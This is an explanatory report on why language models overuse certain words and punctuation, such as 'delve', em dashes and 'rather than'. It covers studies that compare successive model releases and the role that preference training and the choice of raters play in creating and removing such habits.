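OpenAI explains how a reward could spread the word but not why the reward favoured goblins. It says only that it unknowingly gave high scores to creature metaphors. In the parts of the Nerdy prompt that it published, OpenAI tells the model to be playful and appreciate strangeness but doesn't mention creatures. The company also doesn't say whether the scores came from people, another model or a written set of criteria.

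The reward may have amplified a habit that already existed. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model produces, so at least a few must have mentioned goblins before the reward could favour them. OpenAI accepts that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had been noticing mentions of creatures for at least a year before the company explained the pattern.

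Programmers' slang is a plausible source. Engineers have long blamed mysterious faults on gremlins, and a commenter on the LessWrong post quotes an early manual for the Unix operating system in which a gnome collects the characters a user types. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, another commenter suggests that such metaphors are useful because one word can convey hidden and unpredictable complexity. Andy Ayrey, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, guessed that heavy training on code had turned engineers' talk of "cursed" behaviour into a wider verbal habit. Any of these associations could have made goblins seem suitably nerdy to the people or models that assigned the scores. Checking this would require examining the examples or criteria behind the reward, which OpenAI has not published.

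## Successive model versions given the same writing task

Saved chat records and raw answers to a fixed set of prompts both show the model's own rate *m* directly, because a model wrote all of the text and nobody edited it. In chat records, though, a new release may attract users who ask for different things. With fixed prompts, every release gets the same requests, so if one uses "rather than" twice as often as its predecessor, the cause must be the model or the way the service runs it.

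Geng and colleagues had models rewrite abstracts, so the resulting rate describes how those models revise scientific prose. A model may choose other words when it writes a web article from scratch.

### Ten models and one prompt

*AI Tells*, a September 2026 study by the marketing agency Graphite, began with 10,000 web articles that people had published before ChatGPT. Nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families then wrote another 90,000 articles on the same topics. Graphite released the articles and its lists of markers. In October it added Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released six days after the study came out, and the updated study covers ten models and 9,974 matched topics.

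All the models received the same prompt. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), it did not ask them to imitate human authors or avoid known markers. *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the models worked from summaries of the human articles.

Graphite counts three kinds of marker: single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", which are patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". A marker must appear at least twice as often in the model's articles as in the human ones, adjusted for the amount of text. It must also meet a minimum frequency, which excludes expressions that appear only a few times.

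### Which habits faded and which replaced them

Graphite tracked 11 of the best-known markers, including formulaic endings and words such as "delve", and found that their average strength in separating model from human text fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the model family. For Claude, most of the decline came before Opus 5.5. Franzen reports that the markers' combined strength in Opus 5.5 was 53% lower than in Opus 4 but only 6% lower than in Opus 5, which implies a fall of about 50% from Opus 4 to Opus 5.

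Em dash use changed even more. GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than the human writers and 95% less often than GPT-5 did, which implies that GPT-5 used them about 2.4 times as often as people. Opus 5 used 2.92 per 1,000 words, about the human rate. Opus 5.5 uses 0.015 per 1,000 words, 99% fewer, so it is further from the human rate than Opus 5 was.

*SlopBench* found that its median model still used em dashes many times more often than people. This apparent contradiction with Graphite's findings may arise because the human emails and social posts in *SlopBench* contained almost no em dashes, whereas Graphite's human web articles contained many. The two studies also tested different models.

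| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers found | 2,666 | 2,548 | about 3,700 |
| Em dashes | about the human rate | 99% fewer than Opus 5 | 88% fewer than humans |
| Mannered-prose score (humans: 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |
| Divergence from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |

Opus 5.5 has only 4% fewer markers than Opus 5. The decline is clearer over the longer Claude line, from 3,746 in Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6 and then to the two figures in the table. Many of the individual expressions also changed. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 does. Opus 5.5 refers to usefulness more, using "is especially helpful" 12 times as often as Opus 5 and "can help you" eight times as often. Its most extreme habit is pointing out that something is important, and it uses "this matters" 116 times as often as the human writers.

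GPT changed in a similar way. Astra uses "in addition" one-fourteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and "need not" 17 times as often. Astra also defines things by contrast, with expressions such as "rather than" and "not simply", about 12 times as often as people do.

Sol and Astra share 45% of their combined markers, but a larger share of each model's own list. If each model has about 3,700 markers and the combined list has 5,100, then 2,300 appear on both lists, which is about 62% of either model's own. The cutoff for markers, twice the human rate, also exaggerates the turnover. A word that one model uses 2.1 times as often as people and the other uses 1.9 times as often counts as a marker for only one of them, although the two rates are close.

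"Mannered prose" is Anthropic's term for metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Claude's score for it rose by 19% between Opus 4 and Opus 5 and then fell by 37% with Opus 5.5, so a habit can grow over several releases and shrink in the next. Graphite had Opus 5 rate articles on 1,000 of the topics on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than counting words. A Claude model may judge Claude's style more leniently or more harshly than a person would.

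### Distance from human word use

A list of markers contains only what a model overuses, but Graphite's divergence measure also responds to words the model underuses. It compares each word's share of all words in the model's articles with its share in the human articles, then combines the differences into one number, which would be 0 if the shares were identical. The measure doesn't account for phrases or word order.

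Divergence from human word use fell by 19% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. In the GPT line it rose by 8%, from 0.101 in GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.109 in GPT-6 Astra. In the September study's longer comparison, Opus 5 was also closer to human word use than Opus 4, and Astra was further from it than GPT-4.1. Astra's score is now about twice that of Opus 5.5, even though Astra uses the well-known marker words less often than people do, so removing those words evidently does not make a model's vocabulary human.

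Opus 5.5 moved closer to human writing but kept more than 2,500 markers. This is possible because measures of this similarity usually give the most weight to common words, while most markers are fairly rare phrases. A model can bring its use of "the", "and" and "is" closer to the human pattern and still write "looking ahead the" 40 times as often as people do.

A measure of overall word use also doesn't assess the quality of the writing or show whether a reader would take a particular article by Opus 5.5 for human work. Graphite's chief executive, Ethan Smith, told Franzen that he saw differences from one model to the next but no steady trend towards better or worse writing.

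### How many markers would people produce?

Any two large collections of text differ in some of their words, so a count of 2,548 markers is hard to interpret alone. The obvious control is to count the expressions that a second group of human writers uses at least twice as often as the first. Graphite's key findings include no such count for either study.

Chance alone would produce very few markers. Graphite's online results table lists words and phrases that appear in at least 250 articles in one of the collections. Suppose two groups of people each write 10,000 articles and are equally likely to use a certain phrase. To pass as a marker, the phrase would have to appear in about 250 articles from one group and 125 from the other. If the expected number is 188 in both, random variation is typically about 14 articles. The count would have to be more than four times that amount above 188 in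 one group and equally far below it in the other, which would hardly ever happen, even among a million phrases.

Real differences between groups of people are a more serious problem. The human articles have many authors, but a single model wrote each of the other sets. One newspaper's articles would also contain favourite phrases and house rules on punctuation, and comparing 10,000 of them with a mixed human sample could yield a long list of "markers". Graphite's count shows that Opus 5.5 has a recognisable style, but not how much more recognisable it is than one publication's. The articles are available, so anyone could compare one part of the human sample with another and count the markers this rule finds in human writing.

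One habit can also produce several markers. "This matters", "why _ matters" and "matters most" are three entries on the list for Opus 5.5, and all come from its tendency to stress importance. A word used twice as often as in human text and a phrase used 116 times as often each add one to the total. A 4% fall in the count is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5.5 has fewer habits than Opus 5. The large changes in particular expressions are much better evidence, because they don't depend on where Graphite set the threshold.

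The age of the human articles matters less for comparisons between releases. An expression that people started using after 2022 could count as a marker for every model and lengthen every list. But the same human articles are the baseline for both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so changes in human English cannot explain why one uses "is genuinely" 26 times as often as the other.

The use of a single prompt is a more serious problem, because a new release may interpret the same request differently. If Opus 5.5 responded with practical advice more often than Opus 5 did, "can help you" would become more common even if both models used the same words in their advice articles. Testing several prompts for each topic, all specifying the form of the article, would show whether the vocabulary or the kind of article had changed.

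### A magazine's own articles as the baseline

Two months before Graphite's first study, The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) described a similar test with the magazine's own articles. Its journalists gave AI-generated summaries of published articles to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked them to write new versions without web access. The comparison covered 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words.

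Comparing the AI articles only with *The Economist* would risk mistaking its house style for human writing in general, so the journalists also compared them with reporting from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and with excerpts from novels published between 1950 and 2022. If a model differs from *The Economist* in some respect but matches the other newsrooms, the difference reflects *The Economist*'s house style.

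The models no longer favoured "delve", and "tapestry" had become less common. They now overused longer words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences", and nouns made from verbs, such as "expansion", but the word they overused most was "and". ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than people or any other model in the test, and only Claude used more than people did. ChatGPT and Claude also used set patterns such as "not X but Y" more often than people or the other models.

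These results match Graphite's on the em dash in ChatGPT and on contrasts. But The Economist concludes that AI prose becomes more like human prose with every update, while Graphite found GPT moving away from human prose. The magazine ran its test before GPT-6 Astra came out, and it used a different baseline and different measures. Its conclusion may have been right for the models it tested, but it does not hold for updates in general.

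The models used fewer commas and semicolons than people, which the magazine attributes partly to the absence of quotations from experts. They had only a summary and no web access, so had nobody to quote. The summaries are another possible source of bias, because a model wrote them and any marker words they contain could pass into the new articles.

### Contrasts in research papers and speeches

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) tested whether the recent GPT models' habit of defining things by contrast extends beyond web articles to research papers on natural language processing. They gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked for full papers of about 6,400 words. They repeated the task with three Claude models and a smaller set of papers.

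| Uses per 1,000 words | "rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 original papers from 2019 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.23 |
| 45 original papers from 2019 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, used "rather than" no more often than the human authors. GPT-6 Sol used it 18 times as often, and every paper it wrote contained the phrase. The increase from one GPT release to the next is very unlikely to be a quirk of Graphite's prompt, since it appears here with different instructions, genre and human texts. Paper length could hardly account for a twentyfold difference either, though GPT-4o's papers averaged only 1,473 words and may have lacked some of the discussion in which authors usually draw contrasts.

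The models then revised their papers in response to a critical review written by GPT-4o. GPT-6 Sol's rate for "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, while its rate for "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Opus 5.5 used both more often when it revised, and its rate for "X, not Y" rose from 0.07 to 0.32. A release's rates can therefore differ noticeably between drafting and revising, so a comparison of two releases has to keep both the topic and the stage of the work fixed.

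*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) examines how one such habit varies by genre. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect, as in "This is not a setback. It is a beginning." Boggia had three sizes of Claude write short texts in eight genres, counted patterns such as "not X but Y", and compared the results with human texts in seven of the genres. In speeches, the models used the patterns 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for people. In informal answers to questions, the models used them less often than people did, at 1.3 compared with 8.2. The rates in journalism were similar, at 2.0 for the models and 2.4 for people.

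So a model that overuses a construction in one genre may use it normally in another, and a count from web articles alone cannot show this. But Boggia's figures are tentative. Each genre had only 17 to 28 passages from the models, and the human speeches date from the time of Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt. The differences for speeches and informal answers are barely statistically significant, and Boggia acknowledges that neither would remain significant after correcting for tests across seven genres.

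The pattern-matching software also miscounts self-corrections. When Boggia checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of the matches in model text were genuine self-corrections, compared with 17% in human text, where most matches were ordinary uses of "but". If the English version made errors at the same rates, the corrected figures for speeches would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, and those for informal answers would be about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people. The models' overuse in speeches would then be far larger than it first appeared, and their underuse in answers would almost vanish. The study compares sizes of one model family, so it also doesn't show whether Claude's habit grew or shrank between releases.

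### A check on Claude's change of style

Research on reading difficulty independently supports Graphite's finding about Claude. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) gave up to 14 models the same opening requests in chats, coding sessions and school essays. They measured features that make sentences harder to process, including word pairs that never occur in a large sample of human text, strings of three or more nouns, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the conversation is eating its own tail".

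Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. All nine newer models in the study still used more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than people did. The samples were small (seven essay assignments and ten opening topics for chats), and several of the measures are probably correlated. But a different group of researchers, using different tasks and largely different measures, also found that Claude's prose became plainer between these two releases.

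### Measuring the newest releases

Wu and colleagues noted a shortage of comparable measurements, but Opus 5.5 is an exception because several groups tested it within weeks of its release. For other new models, Wu and colleagues propose a protocol in which researchers record the exact model identifier, the time, the interface, the full prompt with any standing instructions, and the reasoning setting. They also recommend giving each release the same tasks and keeping default prompts separate from requests for a particular style.

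The protocol then separates how often a pattern occurs from how often it is out of place:

**incidence = answers containing the pattern ÷ all eligible answers**

**unwarranted incidence = answers with at least one needless use ÷ all eligible answers**

If "rather than" appears in 40 of 100 answers and serves no purpose in 10 of them, its overall rate is 0.40 and its rate of needless use is 0.10. A new release could lower the second rate without changing the first. Readers would probably welcome that, but a count of the phrase would not show it.

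The second figure needs human judgment, which can vary from person to person. Zamaraeva and colleagues had two experienced researchers label about 1,000 uses of "rather than" from published papers. One found 91 of them annoying and the other found 66, but they agreed on only 19. An annoying use is not necessarily a needless one, but people judging needless use could easily disagree in the same way.

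Wu and colleagues also want researchers to discover patterns in one sample of answers and test them in another, because the largest ratios in a long list are often inflated by chance. Suppose a model uses a phrase 580 times and people use it five times, a ratio of 116. Two more human uses would reduce the ratio to 83. The phrase would still be a marker, but its rank could change a lot. Researchers could run this test on Graphite's articles by using half of the topics to find the markers and the other half to measure them.

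None of these word counts covers GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute for Gemini 4. The researchers had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from shared briefs. The newest of these models were Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. The researchers then asked other models to name each text's developer and explain their answers, and compiled the explanations into a profile for each company.

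The profiles match Graphite's counts in several places. GPT hedges its claims and favours balanced contrasts, and Gemini uses many intensifiers and dramatic adjectives. The profiles are descriptions written by models, so they contain no rates, and each one combines several releases from one company. They therefore cannot show whether Gemini 4 uses more intensifiers than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

The profile of Claude includes dashes with spaces around them, which appears to conflict with counts showing that Opus 5.5 has almost stopped using em dashes. Older Claude models in the sample may account for this, or newer ones may have switched to a shorter dash. Graphite counts only the long dash or two hyphens as an em dash, so its counts would miss a shorter dash between spaces. Searching the released articles for the shorter dash would show whether Opus 5.5 stopped using dashes this way or only changed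 the character.

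## How preference training produces overused words

Giving successive releases the same task shows that their word choice differs from people's, but doesn't explain why. A base model's word frequencies should be close to those of the human text it learned from, yet ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" far more often than people do. Juzek and Ward listed the possible causes and tested as many as they could from outside OpenAI.

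### Training data and model design

The overused words may simply be common in the training data. Juzek and Ward did not know exactly which texts ChatGPT had learned from, so they looked for the words in arXiv and PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, and the Leipzig Corpora Collection, which is mostly news.

| Uses per million words | ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts | arXiv | PubMed | Wikipedia | Leipzig (mostly news) |
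|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.17 | 3.20 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| intricate | 163.04 | 17.87 | 6.22 | 2.13 | 4.79 |
| emphasizing | 138.21 | 10.21 | 9.92 | 2.64 | 2.82 |
| surpasses | 4.03 | 11.16 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| boasts | 5.37 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 1.48 | 14.11 |

They found no sign that training data causes the overuse, and for "delves" and "intricate" the figures are convincing. But four of their 21 words were more common in one of the human collections than in ChatGPT's abstracts. "Boasts" was more than twice as common in the Leipzig texts, and "surpasses", "surpassing" and "realm" were more common in arXiv abstracts. For those four words, ChatGPT may only have been reproducing patterns in its training data.

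The cause could also be the model's architecture or an algorithm, such as the one that splits text into units before the model processes it. Testing this properly would require building many models that each differ in one respect, which few researchers can afford. Juzek and Ward instead compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 that share an architecture. The base version had no post-training, while the chat version had fine-tuning and RLHF.

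They gave the base and chat versions the 10,000 human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewritten ones, and calculated the per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. From base to chat, entropy fell by 35% for the human abstracts (from 1.616 to 1.051) and by 46% for ChatGPT's (from 1.633 to 0.886). The two versions share an architecture, so architecture cannot explain why post-training made ChatGPT's text so much more predictable. Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with smaller falls of 7% and 10%.

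This points to post-training, but not specifically to the marker words. ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in sentence structure and organisation, and those differences might make them predictable to another chat model.

### Raters who disliked "delve"

If preference training causes the overuse, people should prefer texts that contain the overused words. Juzek and Ward tested this with 201 participants in India, who chose between two short abstracts of the same paper, both written by ChatGPT-3.5. One abstract had to contain at least three of the 21 marker words, while the other could not contain any of them or any of 21 similar words.

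In half of the 30 test pairs, a form of "delve" appeared in the first sentence of the version with marker words. In those pairs, participants chose the version without marker words about 58% of the time, significantly more often than chance. In the other 15 pairs, they chose the version with marker words about 52% of the time, which could easily be luck. The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.03).

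Juzek and Ward suspect that participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. If so, the experiment came too late to show how raters felt about the word before ChatGPT made it notorious, and those earlier feelings are the ones that matter for explaining its original rise.

The experiment had other problems. Forcing ChatGPT to include particular words sometimes made the abstract worse. In one abstract about spinal injuries, the findings "surpass previous knowledge", an odd claim that a rater might reject whatever they thought of the required word. Only 607 ratings of the test pairs remained after exclusions, and the researchers had not originally planned to analyse the "delve" pairs separately.

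### Llama before and after post-training

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran a follow-up that let the words appear naturally and kept "delve" out of the texts. To find words that become more common after post-training, they first cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue each one.

The Base version had no post-training. The Instruct version was trained to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe answers. It was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate model to score them. Each version produced more than two million words.

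| Uses per million words | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them significantly more often than the human authors had in the real second halves. Of 32 words that earlier research had linked to language models, 28 were among these words. The words that distinguish Instruct from human writers are thus largely ones it came to use more often during post-training.

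The exact increases are less reliable. In a sample of this size, 0.6 per million means one or two uses, so a single extra use by Base could have halved the ratio for "nuanced". "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar and Instruct repeatedly wrote about it.

The comparison also treats post-training as one step. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause because nobody has linked the other differences between the two versions to overused words. That is a reasonable guess, but they could have tested it directly with a version of Llama saved just before DPO.

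### A preference of 52.4%

For the new rating experiment, GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 abstracts from each set. The researchers kept those of 90 to 110 words and discarded any that contained one of their original 21 marker words. That left 8,710 of the 25,000. They then scored each abstract by how strongly its words were associated with post-training:

**score = sum, over every word in the abstract, of (percentage rise from Base to Instruct ÷ 1,000)**

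"Nuanced", which rose by 8,343%, adds 8.3 to the score, while "of", which rose by 2%, adds only 0.002. The researchers paired high-scoring and low-scoring abstracts of similar length on the same subject, and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from Global South countries where English is official or widely used. Nine in ten were from Africa and the rest were from Southeast Asia. The study excluded almost half of them for failing attention checks, answering too quickly or completing too little, which left 4,039 usable ratings.

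Participants chose the high-scoring abstract 52.4% of the time. In a chi-square test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is below 1%, but the test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. The researchers also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between texts. They report its estimate of 52.4% as highly significant, but they tested whether the figure differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published numbers imply a 95% range of about 49.3% to 55.5%, so the regression does not rule out that participants had no preference.

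"Nuanced", the word that had risen most, also seems to have put people off. Participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. The researchers noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" had. The result still fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that raters like the words that post-training promotes.

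Nobody trained a model on these ratings, and Meta's raters may have had different tastes. The high-scoring abstracts may also have shared other features that people liked, such as a certain sentence structure, though the researchers saw no clear sign of this when they read the pairs.

### How a slight lean becomes a large rise

A preference of a few percentage points sounds too weak to explain a word becoming 29 times as common, as "underscore" did in Llama. But training can compound it. Suppose, in an invented example, that raters choose the version with a certain word 55% of the time, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of the word appearing by the same ratio:

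**new odds = old odds × (0.55 ÷ 0.45)ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of rounds. Each round multiplies the odds by only 1.22. If one answer in 1,000 contained the word at the start, the results would be as follows.

| Rounds | Odds multiplied by | Answers containing the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 30 | 412 | 29% |

No rater in this example ever has more than a slight preference, but training pushes in the same direction every time.

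A single long run can have the same effect. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) also uses, training maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number called β sets the size of the penalty. At the optimum, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β) and by a scaling factor that is the same for every answer to the request. A 55% preference corresponds to a difference in reward of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of the preferred answer over the other rise by a factor of exp(2), or 7.4, as they do after ten rounds in the table. Halving β raises the factor to 55.

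With the measured preference of 52.4%, a 29-fold rise would take about 35 rounds, or a β of about 0.03. That preference was for whole abstracts with several favoured words, so the preference for any one word was probably smaller. Real training also stops before it reaches the optimum, and raters may tire of a word once they see it often. This calculation shows only that a small preference could have been enough to cause the rise.

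*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) studied how repeated training affects broad traits, such as a blissful tone, rather than single words. The traits often grew stronger when researchers kept training a model with DPO, but rarely when they trained it only to imitate examples. This fits the idea that preference training exaggerates habits that imitation would mostly copy.

### Models that never acquired the habit

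Preference training doesn't always produce the habits of commercial chatbots. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in 12 versions of open models, saved before post-training, after SFT and, in two cases, after DPO. These versions used the construction 0 to 1.41 times per 10,000 characters, depending on the task, compared with 0.94 times for people and 2.38 to 8.68 times for commercial models. The open models' fairly small size, 7 to 8 billion parameters, may account for part of the gap. But if DPO always promoted the construction, the versions trained with it should have come closer to the commercial models.

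Em dash use also varies between companies' models. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found no em dashes in Llama's output, though other companies' models used them often. Training data alone would not explain this difference, because models trained on similar text should share the habit. The study concludes that training data creates the tendency and post-training determines its strength. Boggia proposes a similar division for "not X but Y". The web is full of advertising copy and motivational posts that rely on emphatic contrasts, and preference training may then favour these contrasts. Boggia considers preference training the more important cause.

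Text from base models already differs from human text in some ways. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured 24 features of style and layout in Ai2's small open model OLMo-1B. The base version differed significantly from human text on 18 of them, and the post-trained version on 22. The average excess over human text grew from 808% to 10,460%, but headings alone account for most of the second figure, so it is weak evidence about vocabulary.

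All this suggests that the result depends on what a developer's preference data happens to favour, and therefore on who did the rating.

### Did "delve" come from Nigeria?

In April 2024, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in a *Guardian* column, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, that ChatGPT may have learned "delve" from the people who trained it. AI companies outsource the work of rating responses and writing example answers to English-speaking countries with low wages. According to Hern, "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English.

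The investor Paul Graham had already offended Nigerians on Twitter by suggesting that "delve" was a sign of bad writing. The programmer Simon Willison described the dispute in a blog post about Hern's column and called Hern's explanation "a pretty solid theory".

The published evidence is thin. Hern gives no figures for "delve" in Nigerian English. The only worker named in the column is a former content moderator in Kenya, and moderating content is a different job from choosing between a chatbot's answers.

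Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 marker words in the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for many national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. This is evidence against a very large difference between varieties, but most of the collections have only about a million words, so the test could miss a moderate one. If Nigerians used "delve" four times per million words and the British once, the two collections would contain about four uses and one use, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

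Neither rating experiment shows that African raters like "delve", or that they like any of these words more than other people do. The participants in India disliked abstracts that opened with "delve". The later participants were mostly African, but they never saw the word because the researchers had removed every abstract that contained it. The experiments also included no British or American raters for comparison.

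Juzek and Ward say that public information about the people who rate chatbot answers is limited. Testing Hern's explanation would require knowing how many of OpenAI's raters were Nigerian, whether they wrote answers or compared them, and how often the preferred answers contained "delve". Even if Nigerian workers introduced the word, a model that only imitated them would use it about as often as they do, and something else would have to raise the rate further. A regional form of English also cannot directly explain why GPT-4.1 mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasize" in most of the languages Juzek studied.

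Juzek and Ward offer two explanations that don't depend on dialect. Raters tend to be young, and most of the overused words were already becoming more popular, so the models may have learned a younger generation's taste. Alternatively, hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality because that is quicker than checking the content. An experiment that varied raters' ages, countries and time limits could separate the two explanations.

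### A liking for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues propose a more general bias. Psychologists have long found that people prefer familiar things that are easy to process. If raters do too, they will reward an answer partly for being typical, whatever its quality.

To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same score for correctness. The study models the reward as

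**reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability under a base model) + noise**

where α is the strength of the liking for typical text. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. According to *HelpSteer* (2023), all of its raters were based in the United States. If the test used that original collection, this bias isn't peculiar to raters in the Global South.

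Among equally useful answers, the bias raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a base model writes "shows" 60% of the time and "reveals" 40%. The probability of "shows" rises to 77% when γ is 3 and to 94% when γ is 7. Other research also places the loss of variety at preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a model's answers stayed varied after SFT but not after DPO.

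The formula explains a model's repetitiveness better than its overuse of "delve". It makes likely words more likely and unlikely words rarer, so a base model that seldom writes "delves" should write it even less after training. The exception would be a context, such as the opening of an abstract, where "delves" was already among the most likely choices.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined ten reward models, which developers use to score answers, and found that most of them gave higher scores to more common English words. The pattern was less consistent after accounting for common words being more positive. Still, a general preference for common words would work against "delve", so its rise needs a more specific explanation.

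### Words inherited from other models

One such cause is text that other models wrote. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ai2 for 20,000 stories, with prompts as short as "Write a story." At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Elara" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Hamilton and Mimno then searched for these words in the public training data of Ai2's OLMo 3.

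| Uses per million words | Elias | Elara | lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in OLMo 3's post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the four models | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |

"Elara" hardly occurs in the novels, so its frequency in the post-training stories is unlikely to come from human fiction. Earlier models probably wrote many of those stories. Some of the datasets have "r1" in their names, which suggests that DeepSeek's R1 model supplied the answers. Hamilton told the news site 404 Media, in *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Man Elias Thorne*, that most models are related because developers generate much of their training data with other models, including those of other companies. That would explain why the same character names recur in stories from four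 competitors' products.

But copying explains only part of the rise. "Elias" was still 46 times as common in the generated stories as in OLMo 3's post-training fiction. "Lighthouse" was about 300 times as common, though it appeared only about twice as often in the post-training stories as in novels. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The difference in prompts may explain some of the gap, because much of the training fiction is fan fiction with established characters, while a bare request for a story leaves the model to use its default names. However, more complex prompts produced similar behaviour.

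The share of stories with at least one of the words grew from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. These figures do not prove that preference training promotes the words, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted answer in each DPO pair. If the rejected answers mentioned Elias just as often, DPO would have had no basis for favouring the name. The data is public, so other researchers could count the words in the rejected answers too. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that safety training steers models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content and leaves them with harmless stories about lighthouse keepers, but they have not tested this.

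A model can also pass on its habits by judging another model's answers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reviews research which found that model judges favour text they can easily predict, prefer typical AI style in creative writing, and score models higher if they share the judge's training data or ancestry. A developer who replaces human raters with such a judge could therefore keep rewarding a habit after human readers have grown tired of it.

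## Whether suppression, user feedback or drift explains the decline

Preference training can make a word rarer as well as more common. If enough raters come to dislike "delve", the process that made the word common will make it rare, without anyone at the company having to ban it. A developer can also remove a word on purpose, or lose it by accident while changing something else. The companies are best placed to know which of these happened, but their public statements mostly describe what they hoped to improve and what users can ask for.

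### What OpenAI has said

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their chats. He called this a "small but happy win", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman celebrates 'no em-dash' update, sparks online debate among ChatGPT Users* (2025). Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* notes that the chatbot used to produce em dashes even when told not to. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI confirmed the change on Threads.

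Altman's claim covered only users who ask the model to avoid dashes. In the mixture identity, users gained a better way to lower *k*, while the model's own rate *m* could have stayed the same. OpenAI may not have worked on dashes specifically. It had announced a new release that same week, and its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes the chat model as better at following instructions in general.

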